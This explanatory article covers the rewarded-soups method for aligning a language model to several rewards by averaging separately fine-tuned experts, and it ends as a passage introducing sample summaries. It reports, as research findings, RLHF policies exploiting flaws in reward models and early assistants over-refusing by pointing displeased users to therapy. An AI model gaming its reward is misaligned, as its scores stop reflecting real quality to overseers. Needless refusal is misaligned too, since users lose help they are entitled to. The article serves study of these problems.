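# Rewarded soups: interpolating policies fine-tuned on separate rewards

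## Fine-tuning a language model when there are several rewards

Rewarded soups is a method for fitting a language model to several conflicting goals. Developers usually finish training a language model on a reward, a single number that estimates how much people would like an answer. But people differ in what they like, and the same person may want a thorough answer to one question and a short answer to the next. *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) proposes fine-tuning a separate copy of the model on each reward, then averaging the copies' parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) in proportions chosen afterwards. The method builds on reinforcement learning with more than one objective and on the earlier finding that averaging some neural networks doesn't ruin them.

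### Training on human preferences

The rewards usually come from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known early recipe, which OpenAI used to build InstructGPT. The team began with GPT-3, a model trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) of internet text. Hired labellers wrote sample answers, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts, producing a supervised model that was the starting point for the later steps. The labellers then ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, and the team trained a second network, the reward model, to predict the rankings.

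A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and outputs one number r. For each pair of answers, training minimises −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected), where σ is the logistic function. Only differences between scores matter. If two answers have equal scores, the model predicts that a person is equally likely to pick either, and if the scores differ by 1, it predicts that a person picks the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time.

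In the last step the supervised model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the parameters so that high-scoring answers become likelier. From here on the language model is a "policy", the usual term for a rule that produces outputs from inputs and that a reward can train. The standard algorithm in this literature is proximal policy optimization (PPO), from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. For each token it takes the ratio q between the probability under the new policy and the probability under the policy just before the update, and an estimate A of how much better than expected that token turned out. It then maximises the average of

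min( q·A, clip(q, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A )

With ε = 0.2, making a good token more than 20% more likely doesn't increase the objective any further, which removes the incentive for large policy changes. Schulman and colleagues tested this clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without it.

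PPO limits each step but not the total distance travelled, and RLHF therefore adds a penalty. Ouyang and colleagues trained on

r(x, y) − β·log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

where x is the prompt, y the answer, π the current policy and π₀ the supervised model. Averaged over the policy's answers, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the two models' output distributions have drifted apart. The reason for the penalty is that reward models are imperfect, and a policy can learn to exploit the imperfections. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, showed this at Anthropic by splitting their comparison data in half and training a reward model on each half. They trained policies on one reward model and checked them with the other. The two scores agreed up to about 150,000 training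 samples and then parted, with the one used for training running higher. How much work the KL penalty does is less clear: Bai and colleagues set β to 0.001 and suspected that they could have dropped it.

Full fine-tuning changes every parameter, so keeping five specialised copies requires storing five complete models. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which avoids most of this storage. The method freezes each chosen weight matrix W₀ and trains only a correction BA, the product of a tall thin matrix and a short wide one, so the layer computes with W₀ + BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 correction has 65,536 trainable parameters, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. B starts at zero, so training begins at the supervised model.

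For GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut a saved copy from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. After training, one can add BA into W₀, and the finished model runs as fast as an ordinary one. Averaging two adapted models is also easy, since half of one plus half of the other is W₀ plus half of each correction. Training time falls much less. Hu and colleagues measured a speed-up of 25%, and each additional reward-trained model still needs its own training run.

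### Where one reward falls short

Suppose a user writes, "My manager humiliated me in front of the whole team today. How do I get back at him?" A policy trained only for helpfulness might lay out an eight-step revenge plan that includes forwarding the manager's private messages. A policy trained only for harmlessness might decline and suggest a counsellor. A policy trained for conciseness might answer, "Write down what he said and take it to HR tomorrow." Each answer would score well on the reward its policy was trained on and badly on at least one of the others.

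Early in their project, Bai and colleagues found that many policies recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. They thought this happened because harmlessness is easier to learn than helpfulness. A flat refusal scores very well on harmlessness, while a helpful answer takes skill, so training put too much weight on harmlessness and too little on helpfulness. The data added to the problem because crowdworkers had marked the more harmful of two answers, which taught the models what to avoid but little about how to respond well to a harmful request. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly fixed this, but the developers still had to choose the trade-off before training and apply it to every user.

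Some of the conflict comes from models' limited ability. Bai and colleagues found that a reward model trained mainly on one of the two goals did much worse than chance on the other, but reward models trained on both kinds of data learnt both, and larger ones did better on both at once. A capable enough model could probably give the humiliated employee an answer that is both useful and harmless. It still could not make that answer both detailed and short, and people disagree about what is best. Ouyang and colleagues screened their labellers and gave them detailed instructions, yet the labellers agreed on only about 73% of comparisons. The same team prioritised helpfulness during training, then asked labellers to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation.

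### The Pareto front and the cost of tracing it

Dominance compares policies on two rewards without assuming how much each reward matters. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every reward and strictly better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other policy dominates. Moving from one policy on the front to another can improve one reward only by lowering another. Here are four policies with invented scores out of ten.

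| Policy | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | On the front? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | yes |
| B | 6 | 6 | yes |
| C | 2 | 9 | yes |
| D | 5 | 5 | no, B dominates it |

Ranking A, B and C requires preference weights as well as scores. The weights, written μ, are non-negative numbers that sum to one, and each measures how much a user cares about one reward. Scalarized multi-objective reinforcement learning, or MORL (MORLHF in some language-model papers), multiplies each reward by its weight and trains a policy on the sum, which is μ₁R₁ + μ₂R₂ for two rewards. At equal weights, B scores highest, with 6 against 5.5 for both A and C. A overtakes B once the weight on helpfulness passes 4/7, or about 0.57, so a user at 0.55 and a user at 0.6 should get very different models.

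This is why MORL needs a fine grid of weights, with a separate training run at each point. If the weights sum to 1 and vary in steps of 0.1, MORL needs 11 runs for two rewards, 66 for three and 286 for four. Rewarded soups would need one run per reward.

Weighted sums also miss some policies on the Pareto front. Suppose we add a policy E that scores 7 for helpfulness and 3 for harmlessness. E is on the front because no other policy dominates it. But E beats A on the weighted sum only when the weight on helpfulness is below 1/3, and beats B only when that weight is above 3/4, so no choice of weights ever picks it. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) states the general result that the policies that are best for some choice of linear weights are only a subset of the Pareto front. The loss is smaller than it sounds, because tossing a coin between A and B for each prompt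 averages 7.5 for helpfulness and 4 for harmlessness, which is better than E on both.

Choosing the weights is a more practical problem. Two reward models may score over different ranges, so equal weights do not guarantee equal influence. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that helpfulness and harmlessness have no natural weighting, and proposes maximising one objective while keeping the others above a minimum level. In *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) warn that training on a weighted loss may also miss updates that would improve every objective at once. They study methods that learn directly from comparisons, without a reward model.

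Rewarded soups now competes with preference-conditioned policies as well as with the grid it was meant to replace. A preference-conditioned policy is a single model that takes the preference weights as an input, so it needs no grid. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) sort existing methods into those that train one model per preference, those that interpolate a few experts after training, and those that train a single conditioned model. They propose a conditioned model and report that, of the methods they compared, it gave the best front on most of their tasks, which had up to three objectives, and took the fewest resources to train.

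Researchers mostly compare whole fronts by their hypervolume, which is measured from a reference point worse than anything of interest, here (0, 0). Each policy covers the rectangle between the reference point and its own scores, and the hypervolume is the area that the rectangles cover together (a volume when there are three rewards). In the table, A covers 18, B adds 24 and C adds 6, for a total of 48. D adds nothing because it lies inside B's rectangle. The measure is appealing because a set of solutions that dominates another always gets the higher value, as *Multiplicative Approximations, Optimal Hypervolume Distributions, and the Choice of the Reference Point* (2013) explains.

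The reference point strongly affects the hypervolume. Replacing B with D lowers the hypervolume from 48 to 41, a loss of 15%. With the reference point at (3, 3), A and C contribute nothing, because each has a score below 3, and the same replacement lowers the hypervolume from 9 to 4. *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) describes the usual choice as a point slightly worse than the worst values on the front. Hypervolumes from papers that use different reference points are not comparable.

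A higher score is usually better, but Rame and colleagues measure the area that the front leaves uncovered, up to an ideal point, so lower is better. With the ideal point at (10, 10), the front in the table would score 100 − 48 = 52.

### Averaging parameters before 2023

Averaging the parameters of two neural networks may produce a network that works badly. A network's output is not a linear function of its parameters, and two networks trained separately can store the same feature in different places, so the average may combine unrelated parameters.

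Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, worked out when interpolating between two networks' parameters fails. They made two copies of a randomly initialized image classifier and trained both on the same data in different random orders. Then they measured the error at points on the straight line between the two copies' trained parameters, αW₁ + (1−α)W₂, for 30 values of α. The error barrier is the largest error on the line minus the average error at its two ends. If the barrier is close to zero (they allowed up to two percentage points), the networks are linearly mode connected.

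For all but the smallest network, when copies split at the random start, the error halfway along the line between their weights was as high as random guessing. When the copies shared the first part of training before splitting, this rise in error disappeared. Sharing 3% of training was enough for a small network on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images, while ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a much larger collection, needed 20%. To check whether copies that split later simply had less time to drift apart, Frankle and colleagues gave two of the networks the full training time after the split, and the result did not change.

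Fine-tuned models share far more than the first fifth of their training, since they all start from the same pretrained network. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues used this in *Model soups* (2022). Practitioners commonly fine-tune a model many times with different hyperparameters (learning rate, number of epochs, data augmentation) and keep only the best. Wortsman and colleagues instead averaged the models' weights and called the result a soup. For their main test, they fine-tuned CLIP, a model pretrained on images and captions, 72 times on ImageNet.

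Averaging the weights of all 72 models gave 79.97% accuracy, below the 80.38% of the best single model. A greedy soup, which goes through the models from best to worst and keeps each one only if adding it does not lower accuracy on held-out data, reached 81.03%. An ensemble, which runs all the models and averages their outputs, reached 81.19%, but the compute needed to run it grows with the number of models, while a soup needs only as much as a single model. On shifted test sets such as sketches, the plain average reached 51.45%, against 47.83% for the best single model and 50.77% for the ensemble.

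Averaging can fail when a very high learning rate carries one copy too far from the others, which is one reason for the greedy selection. All 72 models were also trained to predict the correct ImageNet label, so there was good reason to expect them to finish close together. But training one copy for helpfulness and another for harmlessness pushes them towards different answers to the same prompt, and the 2022 results didn't guarantee that averaging the two equally would produce a usable model.

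## The rewarded soups method and the argument for it

The method relies on the assumption that copies of a model fine-tuned on different rewards will still perform well when their weights are averaged. Rame and colleagues state this assumption as two "working hypotheses", prove some results for simplified rewards, and rely on experiments for the rest.

### The recipe

Training comes first. The developer takes one pretrained, instruction-tuned model and fine-tunes N copies of it, one on each of the rewards R₁ to R_N, with the same algorithm and settings every time. This produces N expert policies with parameters θ₁ to θ_N. The developer then picks mixing weights λ₁ to λ_N, which are non-negative and sum to one, and computes a soup:

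θ_λ = λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂ + … + λ_Nθ_N

From then on, an ordinary network with parameters θ_λ processes the user's prompts, using no more memory or computing time than a single expert.

The formula applies to each parameter separately. Suppose one parameter stands at 0.50 in the starting model, and training moves it to 0.62 in the helpful expert, 0.41 in the harmless expert and 0.47 in the concise expert. For a user who mostly wants help, the developer might choose mixing weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2:

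0.5 × 0.62 + 0.3 × 0.41 + 0.2 × 0.47 = 0.527

For a user who mostly wants short answers, mixing weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 give 0.473. Averaging the changes made by training and adding the average to the starting value gives the same results. The changes were +0.12, −0.09 and −0.03, which average to +0.027 with the first set of mixing weights. They partly cancel, so the soup ends up closer to the starting model than any of the experts. With LoRA, the average is taken over the corrections BA. Averaging the A and B matrices separately would give a different result, because the product of two averages contains cross terms such as B₁A₂.

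To choose the mixing weights λ, Rame and colleagues draw many sets at random, run each soup on held-out prompts, and keep the one that scores highest on the user's reward. Like MORL, this means trying many combinations of weights, but each one requires generating and scoring answers instead of training a model. A developer who already knows the user's preference weights μ can skip the search and set λ = μ. Whether this gives the best soup depends on the shape of the rewards.

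The method has practical advantages besides needing fewer training runs. The experts train without exchanging data, so the runs can happen on different machines or in different organisations. Adding a reward later takes one more run, and when a user's tastes change, the developer only has to change the mixing weights.

Rewarded soups use the same arithmetic as model soups, but for a different purpose. Wortsman and colleagues varied the hyperparameters for one fixed goal to get a single, more accurate model. Rewarded soups instead vary the goal, with the hyperparameters fixed, and keep the mixing weights adjustable because each setting gives a different trade-off. Rame and colleagues also averaged copies trained on the same reward, which mostly reduced the random variation between runs and reached only a small part of the range of preferences. A developer with spare compute can do both by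 averaging several runs per reward and then mixing across rewards.

### Two working hypotheses

Frankle and colleagues defined linear mode connectivity for one measure of performance, the error on a single task. Hypothesis 1 extends the idea to several rewards. For every reward R_k and every choice of mixing weights,

R_k(λ₁θ₁ + … + λ_Nθ_N) ≥ λ₁R_k(θ₁) + … + λ_NR_k(θ_N)

The left side is the soup's score on R_k, and the right side is the average of the experts' scores. In the earlier table, policy A scored 9 for helpfulness and 2 for harmlessness, and policy C scored 2 for helpfulness and 9 for harmlessness. If these are the two experts, their equal soup must score at least 5.5 on both rewards.

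This is a fairly low bar. A developer who keeps both experts and tosses a coin to choose one for each prompt also gets 5.5 on both rewards, without averaging any parameters. Hypothesis 1 does guarantee that performance doesn't collapse between the experts, which was the main worry in the earlier work on averaging. But policy B in the same table scored 6 and 6, so it would dominate a soup that scored exactly 5.5 on both, even though that soup would satisfy the hypothesis.

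Hypothesis 2 is much stronger. It states that for every combination of scores on the Pareto front, some choice of mixing weights gives a soup that achieves it.

Nobody knows the true front for a language model, since a better algorithm, better data or a better starting model might push it outwards. Rame and colleagues therefore define the front relative to a training procedure, as the best trade-offs that fine-tuning can reach with a given starting model, algorithm and settings. They run MORL with everything else unchanged and check whether the soups do as well. MORL is an imperfect reference, because its runs can also fall short of the best policy. In a few experiments the soups outperformed MORL, and the team guesses that this is because averaging also steadies the result, as in model soups. Matching MORL is therefore evidence that soups are as good as the usual compute-heavy method, and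 weaker evidence that they are optimal. Rame and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and point to the word "towards" in their subtitle, *towards Pareto-optimal alignment*.

If Hypothesis 2 holds, then for any user whose satisfaction is a weighted sum of the rewards, μ₁R₁ + … + μ_NR_N, some soup is optimal. The paper calls this Lemma 1. The best policy for the weighted sum can be taken to lie on the Pareto front, since a policy that dominated it would score at least as well on the sum. Because the soups cover the front, one of them has the same scores as that policy.

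The lemma shows that the right mixing weights exist, but not how to find them. In a workshop version of the paper, Rame and colleagues also stress that the guarantee holds only for users whose reward is linear in the trained rewards. The proof extends a little further, to any user whose satisfaction never falls when one of the rewards rises, including someone who cares only about the lower of two scores. It fails for a user who cares about something none of the rewards measures, such as humour when the experts were trained only for helpfulness and harmlessness.

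### When the best policy lies between the experts

Everything so far rests on Hypothesis 2, and there is no obvious reason why a straight line between two experts should come near the best trade-offs. The argument for it starts from the fact that a smooth reward looks like a parabola near its peak. The slope at the peak is zero, so the curvature determines how fast the reward falls nearby. Assume that each expert sits at the peak of its own reward, and that the reward falls off equally fast in every direction:

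R_i(θ) = R_i(θ_i) − η_i·‖θ − θ_i‖²

Here ‖θ − θ_i‖ is the distance from the expert, and η_i is the curvature. A large η_i means that the reward drops quickly as the parameters move away. To find the best policy for a user with preference weights μ, set the slope of the weighted sum to zero:

μ₁η₁(θ − θ₁) + … + μ_Nη_N(θ − θ_N) = 0

Solving for θ gives

θ = (μ₁η₁θ₁ + … + μ_Nη_Nθ_N) / (μ₁η₁ + … + μ_Nη_N)

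This is a soup with mixing weights λ_i = μ_iη_i / Σ_j μ_jη_j, where μ_i is the preference weight and η_i the curvature. This result is Lemma 2, and under its assumptions, for any preference weights, some soup is the best of all policies.

The shortcut λ = μ is exact only when the curvatures are equal. Suppose a user cares equally about helpfulness and harmlessness, but harmlessness has four times the curvature. The best soup is then 20% helpful expert and 80% harmless expert, because the harmlessness reward falls faster as the soup moves away from its expert. Rescaling a reward also shifts the best soup. If two reward models have the same shape but one scores from 0 to 100 and the other from 0 to 10, the first has ten times the curvature.

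RLHF includes a KL penalty, so an expert doesn't reach the maximum of its raw reward. The derivation still works if R_i is defined as the reward minus the penalty. The preference weights sum to one, so the weighted sum of penalised rewards equals the weighted sum of raw rewards minus a single penalty, which is what MORL optimises.

### One mixing weight for every parameter

A real reward is much more sensitive to some parameters than to others, and the sensitive ones may differ between rewards. Lemma 3 allows for this with two rewards. Each reward is still a parabola in every parameter, but the curvature can change from one parameter to the next. (The Hessian, the table of all second derivatives, has to be diagonal, or at least both rewards' Hessians have to share the same axes.)

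For a single parameter, call the curvature of the first reward a and that of the second reward b. The best value of this parameter lies between the two experts' values, and the share of the second expert is

μ₂b / (μ₁a + μ₂b)

This share differs between parameters, but a soup uses the same λ for all of them. Rame and colleagues attribute the whole shortfall to this restriction.

A small example with two parameters, x and y, makes the loss visible. Put the first expert at (0, 0) and the second at (1, 1), with rewards

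R₁ = 1 − 0.8x² − 0.2y²

R₂ = 1 − 0.2(1 − x)² − 0.8(1 − y)²

Each expert scores 1 on its own reward and 0 on the other. The first reward is four times as sensitive to x as to y, and the second is four times as sensitive to y as to x. The user weights the two rewards equally, so μ₁ = μ₂ = 0.5.

The equal soup sits at (0.5, 0.5). Its first reward is 1 − 0.8 × 0.25 − 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.75, and by symmetry its second reward is also 0.75. Choosing between the experts by coin toss would average only 0.5 on each reward. Other mixing weights also satisfy Hypothesis 1. A soup with share λ of the second expert scores 1 − λ² on the first reward, which is never below the required 1 − λ, and the same argument applies to the second reward.

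If each parameter is chosen separately, the second expert's share should be 0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.2 for x, and 0.8 for y. The best policy is therefore (0.2, 0.8). Its first reward is 1 − 0.8 × 0.04 − 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.84, and its second reward is also 0.84. This policy beats the equal soup on both rewards, so Hypothesis 2 fails although Hypothesis 1 holds.

Soups also fall short away from the midpoint. As the preference weights change, the best policies trace a curve from one expert to the other that bows towards (0, 1), while the soups trace the straight line beneath it. The two meet only at the experts, so every soup in between is dominated by another policy. Averaging still captures about three quarters of the possible gain over a coin toss, since a coin toss gives 0.5, the midpoint soup 0.75 and the best policy 0.84.

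The size of the gap follows a general rule. Write d for the distance between the experts in one parameter. Then a soup with share λ of the second expert loses, for that parameter,

(μ₁a + μ₂b) · d² · (λ − best share)²

The total loss is the sum over all parameters. The best single λ is the weighted average of the best shares, and the loss that remains is their weighted variance, multiplied by the sum of the weights. An inequality due to Bhatia and Davis caps the variance of numbers that lie in a known range, and the range of the best shares depends only on the preference weights and on M, the largest ratio between the two curvatures in any parameter. Let Δ be the reward that an expert would lose on its own goal by moving all the way to the other expert, and suppose that both experts would lose the same amount. Then the gap between the best policy and the best soup is at most

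μ₁²μ₂²(M − 1)² / (μ₁μ₂(M − 1)² + M) · Δ

In the example, M = 4 and Δ = 1, so the bound is 0.5625/6.25 = 0.09, exactly the gap between 0.84 and 0.75. The example reaches the bound because its best shares are at the two ends of the allowed range. Here is the bound for other values of M, with equal preference weights and Δ = 1. The soup scores 0.75 in every case.

| Largest curvature ratio M | Most that the soup can lose | Highest possible score of the best policy |
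|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.028 | 0.778 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.167 | 0.917 |
| no limit | 0.25 | 1 |

The distance between the experts affects the bound only through Δ, and when M = 1 the soups are optimal however far apart the experts are. Rame and colleagues use the bound to explain why soups should do worse when the rewards oppose each other, reasoning that more different rewards have more different curvatures. That seems plausible, but the lemma doesn't connect opposition between rewards to M.

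M is also a maximum over every parameter in the network, so a single parameter with an extreme ratio, among billions, makes the bound nearly useless. The actual loss could still be small, since it depends on how widely the best shares vary across the parameters that matter, but the bound doesn't guarantee that.

One way to shrink the gap is to give each parameter its own mixing weight, using the Fisher matrix to estimate curvature. Rame and colleagues consider this promising, but the matrix is hard to compute for billions of parameters. The other way is to train one more model on an even mixture of the rewards and interpolate between it and the original experts. In the example, suppose this run finds (0.2, 0.8) and a user puts 0.75 on the first reward and 0.25 on the second. The best soup of the original two experts gives this user a weighted score of 0.813. A soup of the first expert and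 the new model gives 0.866, and the best possible policy gives 0.868. Adding such a model also improved the front in Rame and colleagues' captioning test, which they took as a sign that their soups weren't strictly Pareto-optimal.

### Averaging parameters and averaging predictions

Lemma 4 compares a soup with an ensemble of the same experts. If the experts are close together, the two give nearly the same output. The lemma doesn't assume any particular shape for the rewards.

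The proof uses a Taylor expansion around the soup, (1 − λ)θ₁ + λθ₂. The first expert differs from the soup by λ(θ₁ − θ₂), and the second by −(1 − λ)(θ₁ − θ₂). To a first approximation, each expert's prediction is the soup's prediction plus a slope times this difference. When the two predictions are averaged with weights 1 − λ and λ, the slope terms have coefficients (1 − λ)λ and −λ(1 − λ), so they cancel. The averaged prediction therefore equals the soup's prediction up to an error that grows with the square of the distance between the experts.

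In a network with one parameter θ that outputs θ², experts at θ = 1.0 and 1.2 have an average prediction of (1 + 1.44)/2 = 1.22, and the soup at 1.1 predicts 1.21. With experts at 1 and 3, the average is 5 and the soup at 2 predicts 4. The gap between the soup's prediction and the average is a hundred times larger in the second case, though the experts are only ten times farther apart.

The lemma is useful only if experts with close weights can still behave differently. For small distances, the difference in their behaviour grows in proportion to the distance, while the soup's error in approximating their ensemble grows only with its square. So there can be a range in which two experts behave differently and a soup still approximates their ensemble, with half the computation of running both experts. The lemma does not establish how wide this range is for a language model.

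Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, point out that if the experts differ only in a final linear layer, averaging that layer's parameters is exactly the same as averaging the logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities for the next token. They also develop the mixing of outputs into a separate method.

However, a soup that imitates an ensemble isn't necessarily optimal, because Lemma 4 only links these two ways of combining experts and doesn't establish that the ensemble reaches the Pareto front.

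### What the lemmas leave unproved for real networks

Rame and colleagues note that linear mode connectivity is an empirical finding without full theoretical guarantees, so they call their assumptions working hypotheses. Lemma 1 assumes Hypothesis 2 outright, Lemmas 2 and 3 assume parabolas, and Lemma 4 assumes closeness.

No general proof for neural networks is possible, because Shi and colleagues constructed a counterexample under the standard KL penalty. Their network has two layers and chooses between three answers. Each of the three rewards gives 1 to a different answer and 0 to the other two, and the starting policy picks each answer with probability 1/3. With β = 1, the best policy for the first reward has logits 1, 0 and 0. The first expert produces these logits with a single active path through both layers, and the other two experts do the same for their answers.

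Averaging scales each path by its mixing weight in both layers, so the soup's logits are λ₁², λ₂² and λ₃². For a user with preference weights 0, 1/3 and 2/3, the best policy needs logits of 0, 1/3 and 2/3, or those numbers plus a shared constant. Without a constant, the mixing weights would have to be 0, 0.58 and 0.82, which sum to 1.39 instead of the required 1. A positive constant would make the sum larger, and a negative one would make the first logit negative, which is impossible for a square. No soup is therefore optimal for this user.

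The loss is small in this case. On reward minus KL penalty, the best soup scores 0.366, compared with 0.370 for the best policy and 0.333 for the starting policy. The example also violates Hypothesis 1 on the raw rewards. An equal soup of the first two experts gives the first answer with probability 0.36, while choosing between them at random with equal probability gives 0.39, because the averaging dilutes what each expert learnt. Shi and colleagues add that the relation between preference weights and the best mixing weights can be complicated, so setting λ = μ may be suboptimal even where a good soup exists.

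*Rewarded soups* also describes a way to make weight averaging fail completely. In a self-attention layer, which lets a model combine information from different tokens, two matrices Q and K affect the output only through their product, so flipping the sign of both leaves the network's behavior unchanged. With single numbers in place of matrices, one copy might have Q = 2 and K = 3, and the other Q = −2 and K = −3. Both products are 6, but the averages are Q = 0 and K = 0. Fine-tuning from a shared start is unlikely to produce such a flip, which is one reason the starting point matters so much.

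The general argument for fine-tuning models from a shared initialization is that it keeps them close to each other. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) gives a bound on merging that tightens as the distance between the models shrinks. *Task Vector Descent* (2026) adds that large networks may be easier to interpolate because they have more parameters than they need. Neither argument guarantees that a particular pair will merge safely.

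Measurements on other kinds of fine-tuning also support connectivity, with exceptions. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports a test on 18 models, each trained twice on the same behaviour with different random seeds. At the lowest point on the straight line between the two versions, the models kept a median of 98% of the gain from training. This strongly supports connectivity when the goal is the same, a setting closer to model soups than to rewarded soups.

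*Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) is closer to the harder case, because its LoRA adapters share a base model but come from different training methods. Some pairs connected smoothly. One pair that did not combined an adapter trained with a method called RIFT and one trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a reward model. Between these two, the loss on correct answers to maths problems rose sharply past the halfway point, from 3.82 to 8.64. DPO's longer answers inflate that measure, but the paper still concludes that interpolation destroyed the solution, despite the shared base model.

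A shared initialization was not enough in *LEMUR* (2026) either. That experiment trained two control policies for a simulated running cheetah from the same initialization, each on a different learned reward. None of the interpolated policies was an adequate compromise, probably because the two policies shared only a random start, as in Frankle and colleagues' tests. Rame and colleagues had made a good pretrained start a condition of both hypotheses. They also doubled the number of training epochs on two tasks to test whether longer training would push the experts too far apart, and the soups still gave good fronts.

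Even where averaging works, the procedure does not optimise the soup for the user's preference weights. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (2026) compares merged models with models trained directly at several target weightings of a reward and a safety cost. Merging had the smallest average gap to the directly trained models, 1.14, against 1.69 for picking the nearest model from a fine grid. But at a weight of 0.9 on the reward, no merged model came close to the reward of the directly trained one. These figures come from a single training seed, so the ranking could change with another run.

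## The first language-model tests: LLaMA-7B on summaries, answers and chat

Rame and colleagues ran their first experiments on LLaMA-7B, an open language model from Meta with 7 billion parameters. They trained experts for five text tasks and tested both working hypotheses on each task, namely that soups beat the straight line between the experts' scores and that soups match policies trained directly on a mixture of the rewards.

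### Five tasks and their reward models

The team first taught LLaMA-7B to follow instructions by training LoRA adapters on Alpaca, a set of example instructions and answers from Stanford. Every expert started from this model and trained with PPO on a single reward. Experts for the same task shared all other settings, including a low learning rate (0.0000141) and batches of 128. Training took one pass through the data, or two for the Reuters task. The KL coefficient β was 0.05 for summaries and 0.2 for everything else. Both values are far above the 0.001 that Bai and colleagues used, but they aren't directly comparable because reward models score on different scales. A strong KL penalty keeps the experts near their starting point, which should make them easier to average.

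All the text experiments together took about 4,000 GPU-hours, or five and a half months on a single graphics card.

| Task | Data | First reward model | Second reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | Reuters articles | GPT-2, completeness | BART, faithfulness |
| Forum summaries | Reddit posts | GPT-2, completeness | BART, faithfulness |
| Technical answers | Stack Exchange questions | DeBERTa, adequacy | ELECTRA, adequacy |
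| Film reviews | IMDB reviews | DeBERTa, adequacy | ELECTRA, adequacy |
| Assistant | Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | larger DeBERTa, adequacy | ELECTRA, adequacy |

GPT-2, BART, DeBERTa and ELECTRA are older, smaller language models that other developers had retrained as scorers. Rame and colleagues downloaded the retrained versions from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and used them unchanged.

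The two summary rewards conflict because a summary that mentions more has more chances to get something wrong. The first reward, which comes from an attempt to reproduce OpenAI's work on summarising from human feedback, favours summaries that cover the whole text. The second detects claims that the text doesn't support.

The rewards conflict much less in the other three tasks. Their reward models come mostly from OpenAssistant, an open project to build a chat assistant, and all of them rate whether an answer is adequate for its question. The models differ in architecture and training procedure, so their scores differ roughly as two examiners' marks do when both follow the same instructions. The assistant task takes its prompts from the data that Bai and colleagues collected on helpfulness and harmlessness, but neither of its reward models measures harmlessness separately, so it doesn't test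 whether soups can trade one against the other.

The outputs were also very short. The team drew each answer's length at random between 16 and 32 tokens, or roughly 12 to 24 English words. That is enough for a one-sentence summary but barely enough to begin answering a technical question from Stack Exchange, and chat assistants now routinely write hundreds of tokens. Two experts can diverge more in structure, tone and content over a longer answer, and these experiments can't show how well averaging works on longer answers.

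### Soups against the straight line and against MORL

After training two experts, the team varied the mixing weight λ from 0 to 1, generated text on test prompts with each soup, and scored it with both reward models. In all the tasks, the front of soups lay above the straight line between the experts, as Hypothesis 1 predicts. The soups therefore offered better trade-offs than choosing between the experts at random.

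To test Hypothesis 2, Rame and colleagues trained one more policy per task on the equal average of the two rewards. The front of soups passed through this policy's scores, so some soup did as well on both rewards without any training of its own. This policy was the only MORL comparison on the question-answering, film-review and assistant tasks, so they tested the hypothesis at only one preference on those tasks.

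For the two summary tasks, the team also trained MORL policies across the whole range of preferences and compared the fronts using their version of hypervolume, where lower is better.

| Task | Rewarded soups | MORL |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters summaries | 0.367 | 0.340 |
| Reddit summaries | 1.176 | 1.186 |

Soups left about 8% more area uncovered than MORL on Reuters and about 1% less on Reddit. These percentages depend on where the ideal point sits. The two fronts share their end points, because MORL with all the weight on one reward is that reward's expert. Moving the ideal point further out therefore adds the same uncovered area to both, which shrinks the percentages but leaves the absolute gap of 0.027 on Reuters unchanged. The Reuters plot in the conference slides by Rame and colleagues spans about 0.8 points of completeness and 1 point of faithfulness, so the gap is around 3% of the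 plotted area.

That is a small loss for skipping the MORL runs between the two experts. The paper reports no repeated runs for the text tasks, so chance differences between training runs could explain either result. The theory predicts that MORL should do slightly better when the two rewards are sensitive to different parameters. This fits the Reuters result, but Reddit gave the opposite result with the same two reward models.

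The MORL baseline is the weaker part of the comparison. The team trained these policies itself, using the experts' settings, so a better multi-objective method might beat both fronts. The team also tried gradient surgery, which removes the part of each objective's update that conflicts with the others, but couldn't get it to work in its setups. So soups matched the simplest form of multi-objective training, at a time when few people had applied any form of it to language models.

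The test scores also came from the same reward models used to train the policies, though on new prompts, so we can't tell from them whether the policies had learnt to exploit those models, as Bai and colleagues' policies did. Such exploitation would raise the scores of the experts, the soups and the MORL policies alike, so it probably matters less for comparing the methods than for judging whether any of the summaries improved. The paper gives no human ratings that would settle whether they did.

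### What the soups wrote

The paper includes eleven summaries of one news story about vigilante mobs in Malawi who killed people they took for vampires. Each summary comes from a soup with a different λ, the share given to the faithfulness expert.

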